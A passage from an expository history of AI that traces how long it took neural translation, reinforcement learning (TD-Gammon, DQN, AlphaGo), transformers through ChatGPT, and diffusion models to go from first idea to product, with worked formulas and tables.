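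The idea returned in September 2014, when three papers appeared within about a week. They used an encoder-decoder, in which one recurrent network turns the source sentence into a list of numbers and a second network produces the translation from that list, word by word. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) credits one of these systems, by Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google, with accuracy similar to that of heavily engineered rivals, given a few extra tricks. But the list had a fixed length, however long the sentence. In *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) found that quality fell rapidly as sentences grew longer or contained more unknown words. Another of the September papers eased the problem with long sentences by adding attention, which lets the decoder look back at individual source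 words.

| Change of method | First statement | First product | Engineering lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech: rules to HMMs | Mid-1970s | 1990 | About 15 years |
| Speech: HMMs with Gaussian mixtures to neural hybrids | About 1990 | 2012, on phones | About 22 years |
| Translation: rules to statistics | 1988 | 2006 at the latest | At most 18 years |
| Translation: statistics to neural networks | 1997 | 2016 at the latest | At most 19 years |

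The second lags are no shorter than the first when counted from the original idea. They are about three years when counted from the 2009 revival and about two from the 2014 revival, but those counts start only once researchers had shown that the ideas worked on modern computers.

### Why Google took two years

When the 2014 papers appeared, Google Translate had been running for eight years. Google had a standard metric, people to rate translations, and between 100 and 1,000 times as much translated text as the public datasets. It still did not switch to neural translation until late 2016.

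For most of that time, hardly anyone worked on it. According to The New York Times' *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016), the engineer Mike Schuster took over the project after the papers, and two colleagues joined him in autumn 2015. They needed two months to reproduce Le's results because his code did not run on Google's new machine-learning software. The team still had three members in March 2016, when they compared their system with the old one on English and French. The new system scored seven points higher on BLEU, which measures how closely a program's word sequences match those of human translators. Engineers usually considered a gain of two points outstanding. Macduff Hughes, the director of Google Translate, suspended all projects on the old system that month.

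An agreed metric made this decision quick, as the DARPA contests had done for HMMs. It may also have discouraged earlier work on neural translation, which scored worse than phrase-based systems for years. BLEU also did not always match human judgment. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16 with an additional training stage, but human ratings did not improve, so they left the stage out of their tests on Google's own data.

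By April, more than 30 people were working on the project, with 2,000 additional GPUs. Speed was the most urgent problem. In February the system had taken ten seconds to translate ten words, and tests with artificial delays suggested that users would notice an eightfold slowdown. Google had been designing its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), partly because Jeff Dean, a senior engineer, had calculated that the company would need two or three times as many computers if each Android user used speech recognition for three minutes a day. One engineer spent two months getting the translation system to work on TPUs. Wu and colleagues measured TPUs as 3.4 times faster than ordinary processors at translation. If the February system ran on ordinary processors, that gain alone would have cut the wait only to about three seconds, so changes to the software must have mattered too.

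The team also needed several smaller ideas. Ordinary LSTM layers worked well in stacks of four but very poorly in stacks of more than eight. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, made eight layers practical. Researchers had popularised them for image networks only in late 2015. Splitting rare words into pieces, an idea from Google's speech recogniser, let the system handle unknown words. Adjusting the search so that it did not favour short translations or skip parts of the source raised BLEU by another point on one test. Finding a good combination took hundreds of experiments, many of which lasted a week.

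Google began using a new system for Chinese-to-English translation in September 2016 and switched eight languages to it in November. Wu and colleagues reported that the new system reduced translation errors by about 60%. Raters scored translations from 0 to 6, and the percentage is the share of the gap between the old system's scores and human translators' scores that the new system closed, rather than a count of mistakes. For English to Spanish, the old system scored 4.89, the new one 5.43 and humans 5.50, so the new system closed 87% of the gap. The lowest figure among six language directions was 58%. The test used only isolated sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, and longer texts would have been harder. Even so, the average gain of about 0.4 points roughly equalled the old system's total improvement since its introduction.

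The switch was much faster than some experts had expected. Hinton thought in 2014 that the follow-up work would take at least five more years, and in February 2016 Hughes guessed three. Dean said they could finish by the end of that year, and they did. Mother Jones' *Machine Learning Has Transformed Google Translate* (2016) quotes nine months for the conversion, which leaves out the long period when the team was tiny. Two years may also be too long an estimate for the field as a whole, since the Chinese company Baidu says it put a neural translator online in May 2015, eight months after the September 2014 papers.

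## Reinforcement learning, from temporal differences to AlphaGo

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. Speech recognisers and translation systems, by contrast, learn from examples that include the right answer. The reward often arrives long after the decisions that led to it. A program learning backgammon by playing makes dozens of moves before it wins or loses, and then has to work out which of them helped.

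Researchers had a checkers program using a form of reinforcement learning in the 1950s, but large companies began using the method in mass-market services only around 2016 to 2018.

### The temporal-difference update

A program could wait until the end of each game and then move its estimate for every position towards the result. Temporal-difference (TD) learning moves each estimate towards the next estimate instead. Let V(s) be the estimated chance of winning from position s, let s′ be the next position, and let r be any reward received on the way. The update is

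V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)]

The learning rate α sets the step size, and the discount γ makes later rewards count less. In a board game, the reward r is zero until the end, and γ can be 1.

An example from Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, shows why this can work better than waiting. A program reaches a position it has never seen, which leads to one that it knows wins only 10% of the time. On this occasion it gets lucky and wins. If its first estimate for the new position was 0.5 and α is 0.1, the two methods give:

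- TD learning: 0.5 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.1 − 0.5) = 0.46
- Waiting for the result: 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55

TD learning correctly lowers its estimate of the new position, while the other method raises its estimate because of a lucky win. The weakness of TD learning is that the next estimate may be wrong, as most are early in training.

A variant called TD(λ) also corrects the positions before s, by amounts that shrink with distance. With λ = 0.7, the position one step earlier gets 70% of the correction and the one before that gets 49%.

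### From checkers to backgammon

According to Sutton, Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program was the earliest use of a temporal-difference method. The program compared its evaluations of successive positions and used the difference to adjust the earlier one. But this update was one part of a large program, and Sutton wrote that nobody had studied such methods on their own or understood why they worked. In 1988, 29 years after Samuel's paper, Sutton isolated the update, treated it as a general method of prediction, and proved that it settles on the right answer in some special cases.

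In 1989 Chris Watkins, a doctoral student at Cambridge, extended the idea from judging positions to choosing actions. His method, Q-learning, estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next situation. The program doesn't need to know the rules of its environment, because it learns from what happens when it acts. It can also try random actions while still learning about the best ones.

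Gerald Tesauro at IBM combined TD(λ) with a neural network in TD-Gammon, which he first described in 1992. The network took a backgammon position as input and estimated the chance of each outcome. The program scored every legal move and played the best one. It trained by playing both sides. Because the network's weights started out random, the first games could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60.

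Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reports that a network with 40 hidden units and no built-in knowledge of strategy reached a strong intermediate level at backgammon after 200,000 games. This matched Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had learned from expert games and won a computer tournament in 1989. Adding Neurogammon's hand-designed inputs made TD-Gammon much stronger than Neurogammon. The first version with these inputs lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players in 1991, and a later version lost to a former world champion, Bill Robertie, by one point over 40 games. Experts changed a standard opening after the program's analysis showed that another move was better.

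### Why the success did not spread

Early attempts to repeat TD-Gammon's success in chess, Go and checkers did less well, and many researchers concluded, with good reason, that backgammon was a special case. Tesauro pointed out that the dice force a program to visit many different positions, whereas a program playing itself at chess may repeat a narrow range of games and never discover its mistakes. Backgammon games also end even when both sides play at random. The chance of winning changes smoothly from one position to the next, and simple rules such as "exposed pieces are bad" produce better play than a typical beginner's. In chess or Go, the value of a piece depends much more on the pieces around it.

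In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) tested how much TD learning mattered by training a backgammon network without it. They started with a network of about 4,000 weights, all zero, made a slightly altered copy, and had the two play a few games. If the copy won clearly enough, they moved the original's weights 5% of the way towards the copy's. After 100,000 rounds the network won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Pollack and Blair argued that this roughly equalled Tesauro's 1992 networks, a comparison he partly disputed, but they did not claim to match the later TD-Gammon. A method this crude would fail at most problems of that size, so its success suggests that backgammon was unusually easy to learn by self-play.

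In the 1990s researchers showed that Q-learning and similar methods could diverge when combined with a neural network, meaning that their estimates could grow without limit instead of settling. Most of the field moved to simpler linear formulas, which had better guarantees but needed people to design the inputs.

### The Atari agent

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, returned to neural networks after AlexNet. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a convolutional network to play seven video games from the 1970s and 1980s. The network received the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels, and produced a Q value for each joystick action. They used the same design and settings for every game, apart from one small timing change for Space Invaders.

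Two additions made this deep Q-network (DQN) stable. The first, experience replay, was already in the 2013 version, and Long-Ji Lin had described the idea by 1993. The program stored its last million steps and trained on random samples of 32 instead of on each step as it happened. Training in order would skew the network towards whatever the program was doing at that moment, because consecutive screens are nearly identical and a program moving left collects mostly examples from the left side of the screen.

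DeepMind added the second, a target network, in a 2015 paper in *Nature*. The Q-learning update moves an estimate towards a target that includes the network's estimate for the next screen. The two screens look alike, so raising the first estimate also tends to raise the target, which can keep moving away as the estimate approaches it. DeepMind therefore calculated the targets with a frozen copy of the network and refreshed the copy every 10,000 updates. Replay mattered more than the target network, at least on Breakout, where the average score was 317 with both additions, 241 without the target network, 10 without replay and 3 with neither.

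The results in 2013 were uneven:

| Game | DQN | Expert human |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 3,690 |
| Q*bert | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 28,010 |

Mnih and colleagues attributed the worst scores to games that need a long-term strategy. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that the agent had by then played 49 games. It beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of them and exceeded 75% of a professional tester's level on more than half. The remaining hard games took longer. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, dates success across a set of 57 games to 2020.

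Q-learning, trained convolutional networks and experience replay all existed by 1993, 20 years before anyone combined them in this way. Limited computing power explains part of the delay. Training on one game took very roughly 2 to 8 quadrillion operations, estimated from the size of the network and the 10 million frames of training. The mid-1990s workstation that would have needed over a century to train AlexNet would have needed between eight months and two and a half years for this, which is still too slow for trial and error. A well-funded laboratory could have tried it several years before 2013, but the theory and the failures after TD-Gammon made it look unlikely to work.

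### How AlphaGo worked

Go was harder for computers than chess because a typical position has about 250 legal moves, and nobody had written a good formula for judging who was ahead. The best programs before AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006. To judge a position, the program plays many quick games from it with partly random moves and counts the wins. It keeps a tree of the moves it has tried and tries the promising ones in more games. These programs reached a strong amateur level.

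DeepMind added neural networks that told the search where to look and who was winning. It trained them in three stages:

1. A policy network with 13 layers learned to predict human experts' moves from 30 million positions played on an online Go server.
2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself. The training made the moves in won games more likely and the moves in lost games less likely, a method called policy gradient learning.
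3. The improved copy then played millions of games against itself, and a value network learned to predict the winner from a position in each one.

During a match, AlphaGo repeatedly followed moves down the tree, choosing at each position the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability that the policy network gives it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. A move with Q = 0.55, P = 0.4 and n = 79 scores 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.60. Another with Q = 0.48, P = 0.2 and n = 9 scores 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68, so the search explores the second move next even though its results so far are worse. When the search reached a new position, the program averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick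 game, and updated Q for every move on the path. After thousands of repetitions, it played the move it had tried most often.

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) report in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none, a result that experts had thought was at least a decade away. The distributed version used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. In March 2016 a stronger version, running on 48 of Google's TPUs, beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one.

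AlphaGo is only loosely connected to Samuel, Sutton and TD-Gammon, though popular histories often present it as their descendant. DeepMind trained its value network on the final results of games, and Sutton had presented TD learning as an improvement on that approach. AlphaGo's policy gradient method came from separate work, which Ronald Williams had set out by 1992 under the name REINFORCE. The network trained with that method did not guide the search in matches, because the one trained to imitate humans worked better there. The program did inherit self-play and a learned judgement of positions from the earlier programs, but it drew more directly on tree search from 2006 and the deep convolutional networks that followed AlexNet. Counted from those, the delay was four to ten years, rather than the 28 from Sutton's paper.

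The final stage was even faster. In December 2014, groups at DeepMind and the University of Edinburgh independently published networks that predicted expert Go moves, and AlphaGo beat Fan Hui ten months later.

### From games to products

AlphaGo was a demonstration that DeepMind did not sell, and few people needed a program that could beat Lee Sedol at Go. When Kumaran and Hassabis described the Atari agent in 2015, the only products they mentioned were ones they hoped for, such as a Google app that could plan a backpacking trip.

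TD-Gammon had become a product much earlier. Pollack and Blair note that IBM kept the program's trained weights secret except to help sell the OS/2 Warp operating system, and they cite a games package that reached shops in September 1995. This was probably one of the first commercial uses of reinforcement learning, though a small one.

The date of reinforcement learning's first wide use depends on whether one counts "bandit" methods, which learn from an immediate reward such as a click and ignore any later effects. By 2016 Microsoft was using one to choose stories for the MSN home page. In 2018 Facebook reported that a deep Q-network had replaced its older system for deciding which notifications to send, and Google described a version of YouTube's recommendation system trained with REINFORCE. These two are clearer cases because both companies were using methods designed for long-term reward,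 in services with over a billion users. Chatbots trained on human feedback followed in 2022.

| Method | First statement | First product | Engineering lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD learning | 1959 inside Samuel's program, 1988 as a general method | 1995, backgammon | 36 or 7 years |
| Q-learning | 1989 | 2018 at the latest, notifications | At most 29 years |
| Q-learning with a deep network | 2013 | 2018 at the latest, notifications | At most 5 years |
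| REINFORCE | 1992 | 2018 at the latest, recommendations | At most 26 years |

Tesauro identified one reason for the wait in 1995, when he wrote that reinforcement learning had produced few practical successes despite years of attention. A computer can simulate backgammon perfectly and play as many games as needed, but a robot has to move real parts, and a trading program has only a fixed amount of market history to learn from. Facebook and YouTube could not simulate their users either, but they had enough users to collect the experience directly. Faster chips alone would not have given a smaller company that much experience to learn from.

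## From the transformer to ChatGPT, 2017 to 2022

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 65 months later, in November 2022. The dates only partly support Scott Alexander's claim that most of that time went into scaling up. Published training compute rose about 14,000-fold in the first 35 months, up to GPT-3. OpenAI spent the remaining 30 months mostly tuning its models and turning them into products. Customers of other companies were also using transformers well before ChatGPT, often without knowing it.

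### How attention works

Attention was introduced to fix a problem with the encoder-decoders of 2014, which compressed each source sentence into a single list of numbers. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio instead kept a separate list for each source word. Before producing each word of the translation, their network scored every source word for relevance, converted the scores into weights that added up to 1, and took the weighted average of the lists.

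With the same training data, adding attention raised the BLEU score for English-to-French translation from 17.8 to 26.8. A phrase-based system still scored higher, at 33.3, largely because the network's vocabulary was limited to 30,000 words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, a version of the network trained for longer scored 36.2, compared with 35.6 for the phrase-based system.

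This network was still recurrent. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and let attention connect the words. For each word, the transformer calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with every word's key to decide how much of each value to use:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) × V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d is the length of each key. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Without the division by √d, long keys would produce such large scores that nearly all the weight would fall on one word, and the slopes used in backpropagation would be close to zero.

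In the phrase "river bank flooded", for example, the query for "bank" might be (1, 1, 1, 1). The program multiplies the query by each key, position by position, and adds up the products. It then divides each sum by the square root of d, which is 2 here because d is 4. Real values are lists of numbers, but this example uses a single number for each.

| Word | Key | Score | Score / 2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
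|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (2, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 10 |
| bank | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 4 |
| flooded | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 6 |

The new number for "bank" is 0.67 × 10 + 0.24 × 4 + 0.09 × 6 = 8.2. Most of it comes from "river", so later layers can treat the word as the side of a river rather than a place to keep money. The standard transformer made eight such calculations side by side in each layer, with different learned weights. A version with only one scored 0.9 BLEU points lower. A weighted average ignores word order, so the team added numbers to the input that marked each word's position.

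### Why removing recurrence helped

A recurrent network has to process words one at a time, which leaves much of a GPU idle. A transformer layer can process them all at once. When a transformer is trained to translate, the correct translation is already known, so it can also predict every word of it at once, as long as each prediction is made without seeing that word or the ones after it. After training, it still has to generate new text one word at a time.

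The disadvantage of attention is that it compares every word with every other, so a passage of 1,000 words needs a million scores. Vaswani and colleagues calculated that attention still needed less computation than recurrence when the number of words in a sentence was smaller than the number of values representing each word. The standard model used 512 values per word, and most sentences have far fewer words than that. Attention also links distant words in one step, which makes long-range connections easier to learn than in a network that passes information along word by word.

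The larger transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on English to German, two points above the best earlier systems, including combinations of models. It trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs, using about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. On English to French it scored 41.8, although one passage of the paper gives 41.0. Google's best combination of models from 2016 had scored 41.2 after nearly 50 times as much computation. A smaller transformer, trained for 12 hours, beat every earlier system on English to German but not on English to French.

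The transformer's first description, first working demonstration and first win over rival designs all came in a single paper. Convolutional networks had taken 23 years to go from a demonstration on digits to beating rival methods on photographs. By 2017 translation researchers already had GPUs, tens of millions of sentence pairs and an agreed metric, so they could show almost immediately that a new design was better.

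### GPT-1, BERT and GPT-2

| Date | System | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Transformer | 213 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | Attention without recurrence |
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | About 110 million | Roughly 10²⁰ | Pretraining on books |
| October 2018 | BERT | 340 million | 5.3 × 10²⁰ | Context from both sides |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | Not published | Tasks without further training |
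| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | Learning from examples in the prompt |
| July 2021 | Codex | 12 billion | No exact figure published | Training on public code |
| Early 2022 | InstructGPT | Up to 175 billion | 5.2 × 10²¹ on top of GPT-3 | Human feedback |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Not published | Not published | Conversation, open to the public |

Vaswani's team had built the transformer for translation, and OpenAI's GPT-1 used it for pretraining, in which a network first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text and then trains briefly on a particular task. Researchers had already tried this with recurrent networks in 2015. GPT-1 needed a month on eight GPUs, which OpenAI listed as a drawback because many earlier methods trained a small model on a single GPU.

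Google's BERT followed four months later. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) hid 15% of the tokens in each passage and trained the network to recover them from the words on both sides. The larger version averaged 82.1 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, compared with 75.1 for GPT-1. A smaller version, built to match GPT-1's size, scored 79.6, so most of the improvement came from the training method and data, not size. Adapting the trained model to any of the tasks took at most an hour on one of Google's TPU machines.

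GPT-2 went back to predicting the next word. It had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2 could attempt translation, summarising and question answering without training on those tasks. It was often bad at them, and on one benchmark it answered only 4% of factual questions correctly.

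OpenAI withheld the full model at first because it feared misuse. It published a version that was 8% of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review, and then larger ones. It released the full model in November 2019, nine months after announcing it.

### Scaling laws and GPT-3

OpenAI's researchers next measured how much bigger models would help. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. If the model gives the right token a probability of p, the loss is −ln p, averaged over the test text. With plenty of training text, the loss followed a simple formula:

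L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling N, the number of parameters excluding those that store the vocabulary and word positions, cuts the loss by about 5%. The formula gives a loss of 2.3 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1.6 for one with 175 billion, so the typical probability the model assigns to the right token would rise from about 10% to 20%. Similar formulas held for data and compute, while the network's shape had little effect on the loss within wide limits.

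These formulas gave OpenAI a reason to pay for a much larger model, though GPT-3 would be more than 100 times the size of any model in the experiments. The formulas predicted only the loss, and nobody knew which abilities a lower loss would bring.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most extra compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, a company should make its model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this recipe to GPT-3's size. The recipe was wrong, or at least far from ideal. Hoffmann and colleagues revised it in 2022, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes. They recommended increasing model size and data at about the same rate, which means that GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

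GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called their approach a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of GPT-2's, with more varied data. A user could put a few worked examples in the prompt, and GPT-3 would often continue the pattern without any change to its weights. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, it scored 81.5 without examples, compared with 55 for GPT-2. With examples, it answered 71.2% of the questions on a trivia test, beating models trained specifically for such questions under the same conditions. But it scored only 34 to 40% on ANLI, a logical-inference test where guessing would get about 33%.

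*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes GPT-2 as functionally similar to GPT-3, and reports that experts found it remarkable that GPT-3 had gained such abilities through scale alone. Scaling up was itself an engineering project. One expert compared it to a particle accelerator experiment because it needed separate teams for infrastructure, algorithms and testing. When Brown and colleagues discovered that a bug had left some test material in GPT-3's training data, retraining was too expensive, so they dropped the worst-affected tests.

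### Codex and Copilot

OpenAI next turned to computer code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex. *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (2022) describes Codex as a descendant of GPT-3, trained further on public code from GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. Codex solved 28.8% of a set of short programming problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. The largest Codex model had less than a tenth of GPT-3's parameters, so this gain came from the choice of training data.

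GitHub built Codex into Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, and opened a preview in June 2021. It began charging individual users a year later. June 2021 is the better date for the first product, because programmers were already using the preview for real work. In February 2022, before the paid launch, *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* called Copilot a production tool.

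### Learning from human feedback

GPT-3 predicted text, which is different from following instructions. When somebody asked it in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more requests for stories. That was a plausible continuation, because such requests often appear in lists, but it was useless to the person asking.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, changed this behaviour with about 40 contractors and a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They called the resulting models InstructGPT and trained them in three steps:

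1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the model. A second network, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the answers they preferred.
3. The tuned GPT-3 answered 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored its answers. A policy gradient method, related to the one in AlphaGo, made high-scoring answers more likely.

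The reward model learns from pairs of answers, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. If two answers have scores a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

A lead of 2 points gives a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the contractors' choices as closely as possible. In the third step, the team also penalised the model for moving too far from its behaviour after the first step, because otherwise it could find strange answers that the reward model scored too highly.

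Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made up facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The final tuning of the largest model took about 1.6% as much computation as GPT-3's training.

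The comparison favoured InstructGPT somewhat, because customers had written many of the test prompts for earlier versions of it. But it also won on prompts written for GPT-3, and with raters who had not produced any of its training data. The comparison measured people's preferences rather than the models' ability. InstructGPT still accepted false premises. When asked why people should eat socks after meditating, for example, it offered several theories. The tuning also made performance worse on some standard benchmarks.

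Researchers introduced RLHF in 2017, at almost the same time as the transformer, for simulated robots and Atari games. They began applying it to language models in 2019, initially to control the style of their text and to write summaries. Work on feedback therefore overlapped with work on scale, so adding the time each took would overstate the total.

### The launch of ChatGPT

ChatGPT combined these methods with a newer base model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. OpenAI tuned the model on conversations and released it on a free website on 30 November 2022 as a research preview. A million people signed up within five days. Outside analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

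Demand of this size was hard to foresee from how customers used the earlier models. Chat made up only 8.4% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues classified, far behind writing tasks such as stories. But those customers had chosen a tool for developers, while ChatGPT let anyone ask a question without learning how to write a prompt.

### How much of the delay was scaling

Alexander's claim narrowly holds if all the time up to GPT-3 counts as scaling, since those 35 months are 54% of the total. Training GPT-3.5 would add to that share, but OpenAI has not published how much compute it used. However, the 35 months also included work that may not count as scaling, namely BERT's training method, the discovery that GPT-2 could attempt tasks without further training, and the scaling laws.

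GPT-3 took until 2020 partly because nobody in 2017 had good evidence that a model of its size would be worth the money. GPT-1, GPT-2 and the scaling laws gradually provided that evidence. The chips were already on sale in 2017. At the speed Vaswani and colleagues assumed for their GPUs, 10,000 of them could have completed GPT-3's training in about 38 days, although making so many work together would have been difficult and they would have run more slowly. A new method that behaved differently from the transformer would need its own evidence, even if a company already owned enough chips.

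InstructGPT suggests that a useful assistant did not need GPT-3's full scale. Its base model with 1.3 billion parameters was slightly smaller than GPT-2, from 2019, and took 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, less than 1% of GPT-3's total. With the right tuning, OpenAI might have built a model that people would prefer to GPT-3 before GPT-3 existed, although the small model did learn from a larger reward model, with 6 billion parameters. It is much less certain that the public would have wanted such an assistant. On a test of truthfulness, the tuned model did slightly worse than an untuned model of the same size. Scale probably mattered more for making an assistant good enough to become popular than for making one at all.

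ChatGPT was also a late product by the standard used for the other cases.

| Product | Date | Months after the transformer | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT in Google Search | October 2019 | 28 | People searching in English in the United States |
| GPT-3 programming interface | June 2020 | 36 | Customers from a waiting list |
| GitHub Copilot | June 2021 | 48 | Programmers in a preview |
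| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 65 | The public, in many countries |

Google began using BERT, a transformer model, in its search engine 28 months after the transformer was published, so the engineering lag to a product in regular use was at most 28 months. At launch, BERT helped interpret about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. Training the larger published version of BERT took only 23 times as much compute as training the 2017 translation model, and about one six-hundredth as much as training GPT-3. Products became more capable and much more widely used in the 37 months between BERT's launch in search and ChatGPT's release, so the full 65 months include some adoption time as well as engineering lag.

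Caution about release also lengthened the public's wait, though it is hard to say by how much. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months, but this did not stop it from developing GPT-3. It kept a waiting list for access to GPT-3's interface until November 2021, and Ouyang and colleagues note that OpenAI employees supplied the first names on it. Google announced a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021 but had not opened it to the general public when ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its paying customers in January 2022, ten months before it released ChatGPT to the public.

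## Diffusion models and image generation, 2015 to 2022

A diffusion model makes an image by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Stanford University, published the method with three colleagues in March 2015. The best-known products based on it, DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, reached the public in 2022. The engineering lag was about seven years, but hardly anyone worked on the method for the first four.

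### Adding noise and removing it

The idea for diffusion models came from the physics of diffusion. Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (2023) gives the example of a drop of ink in water. The drop's first shape is hard to describe mathematically, but the ink eventually spreads into an even pale blue, which is easy to describe. If the spreading is divided into small enough steps, each step can be reversed.

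To train a diffusion model, a program adds noise to photographs and trains a neural network to remove it. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove the noise step by step to produce a new picture.

The usual form of the method comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. After t steps of noise, a pixel has the value

x(t) = √a × x(0) + √(1 − a) × ε

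Here x(0) is the original pixel, on a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, and ε is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number a falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at step 1,000, when only about 0.6% of the original pixel value remains. With this formula, the training program can calculate the noisy pixel at any step directly instead of adding noise up to a thousand times.

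The network receives the noisy image and the step number, and guesses the noise. Its training loss is the squared error of that guess, averaged over pixels, images and steps:

Loss = (ε − guess)²

At step 315 of Ho and colleagues' schedule, a is about 0.36, so the two square roots are 0.6 and 0.8. Suppose a light grey pixel has the value 0.5 and the random number is −1:

- The noisy pixel is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.5, a dark grey.
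- If the network guesses −0.9, the loss is (−1 + 0.9)² = 0.01.
- The guess implies an original value of (−0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) / 0.6 = 0.37, fairly close to 0.5.

Nobody could separate noise from picture using one pixel, so the network relies on the pixels around it.

To generate an image, the program removes only a small part of the predicted noise, adds a little fresh noise and runs the network again. Small steps make the network's task easier because the reverse of a very small step is also a simple bell curve, so the network mainly has to estimate its centre, a fact used in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015). But one image can take a thousand runs of the network.

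### Four papers

Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, small photographs, tree bark and artificial patterns of overlapping circles. They measured the probability the trained model assigned to real images it had not seen. The model set a record on the circles. On the digits, it scored 317 bits by a rougher estimate, slightly below the 325 bits of generative adversarial networks, a new rival method. The pictures it generated were poor. Sohl-Dickstein told Quanta Magazine that he would squint at one and think "that colored blob looks like a truck".

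Later papers mostly report the Fréchet inception distance (FID). To calculate it, researchers run real and generated images through an image-recognition network and compare the statistics of its outputs. Lower is better, and FID usually matches human judgement.

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, derived a similar method in a different way. They trained a network to estimate the score, which is the direction in which to change each pixel to make an image more probable. To generate an image, they took 100 steps at each of ten noise levels, starting with the strongest. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs, their FID was 25.32, close to that of good adversarial networks, and they set a record on another measure, the inception score.

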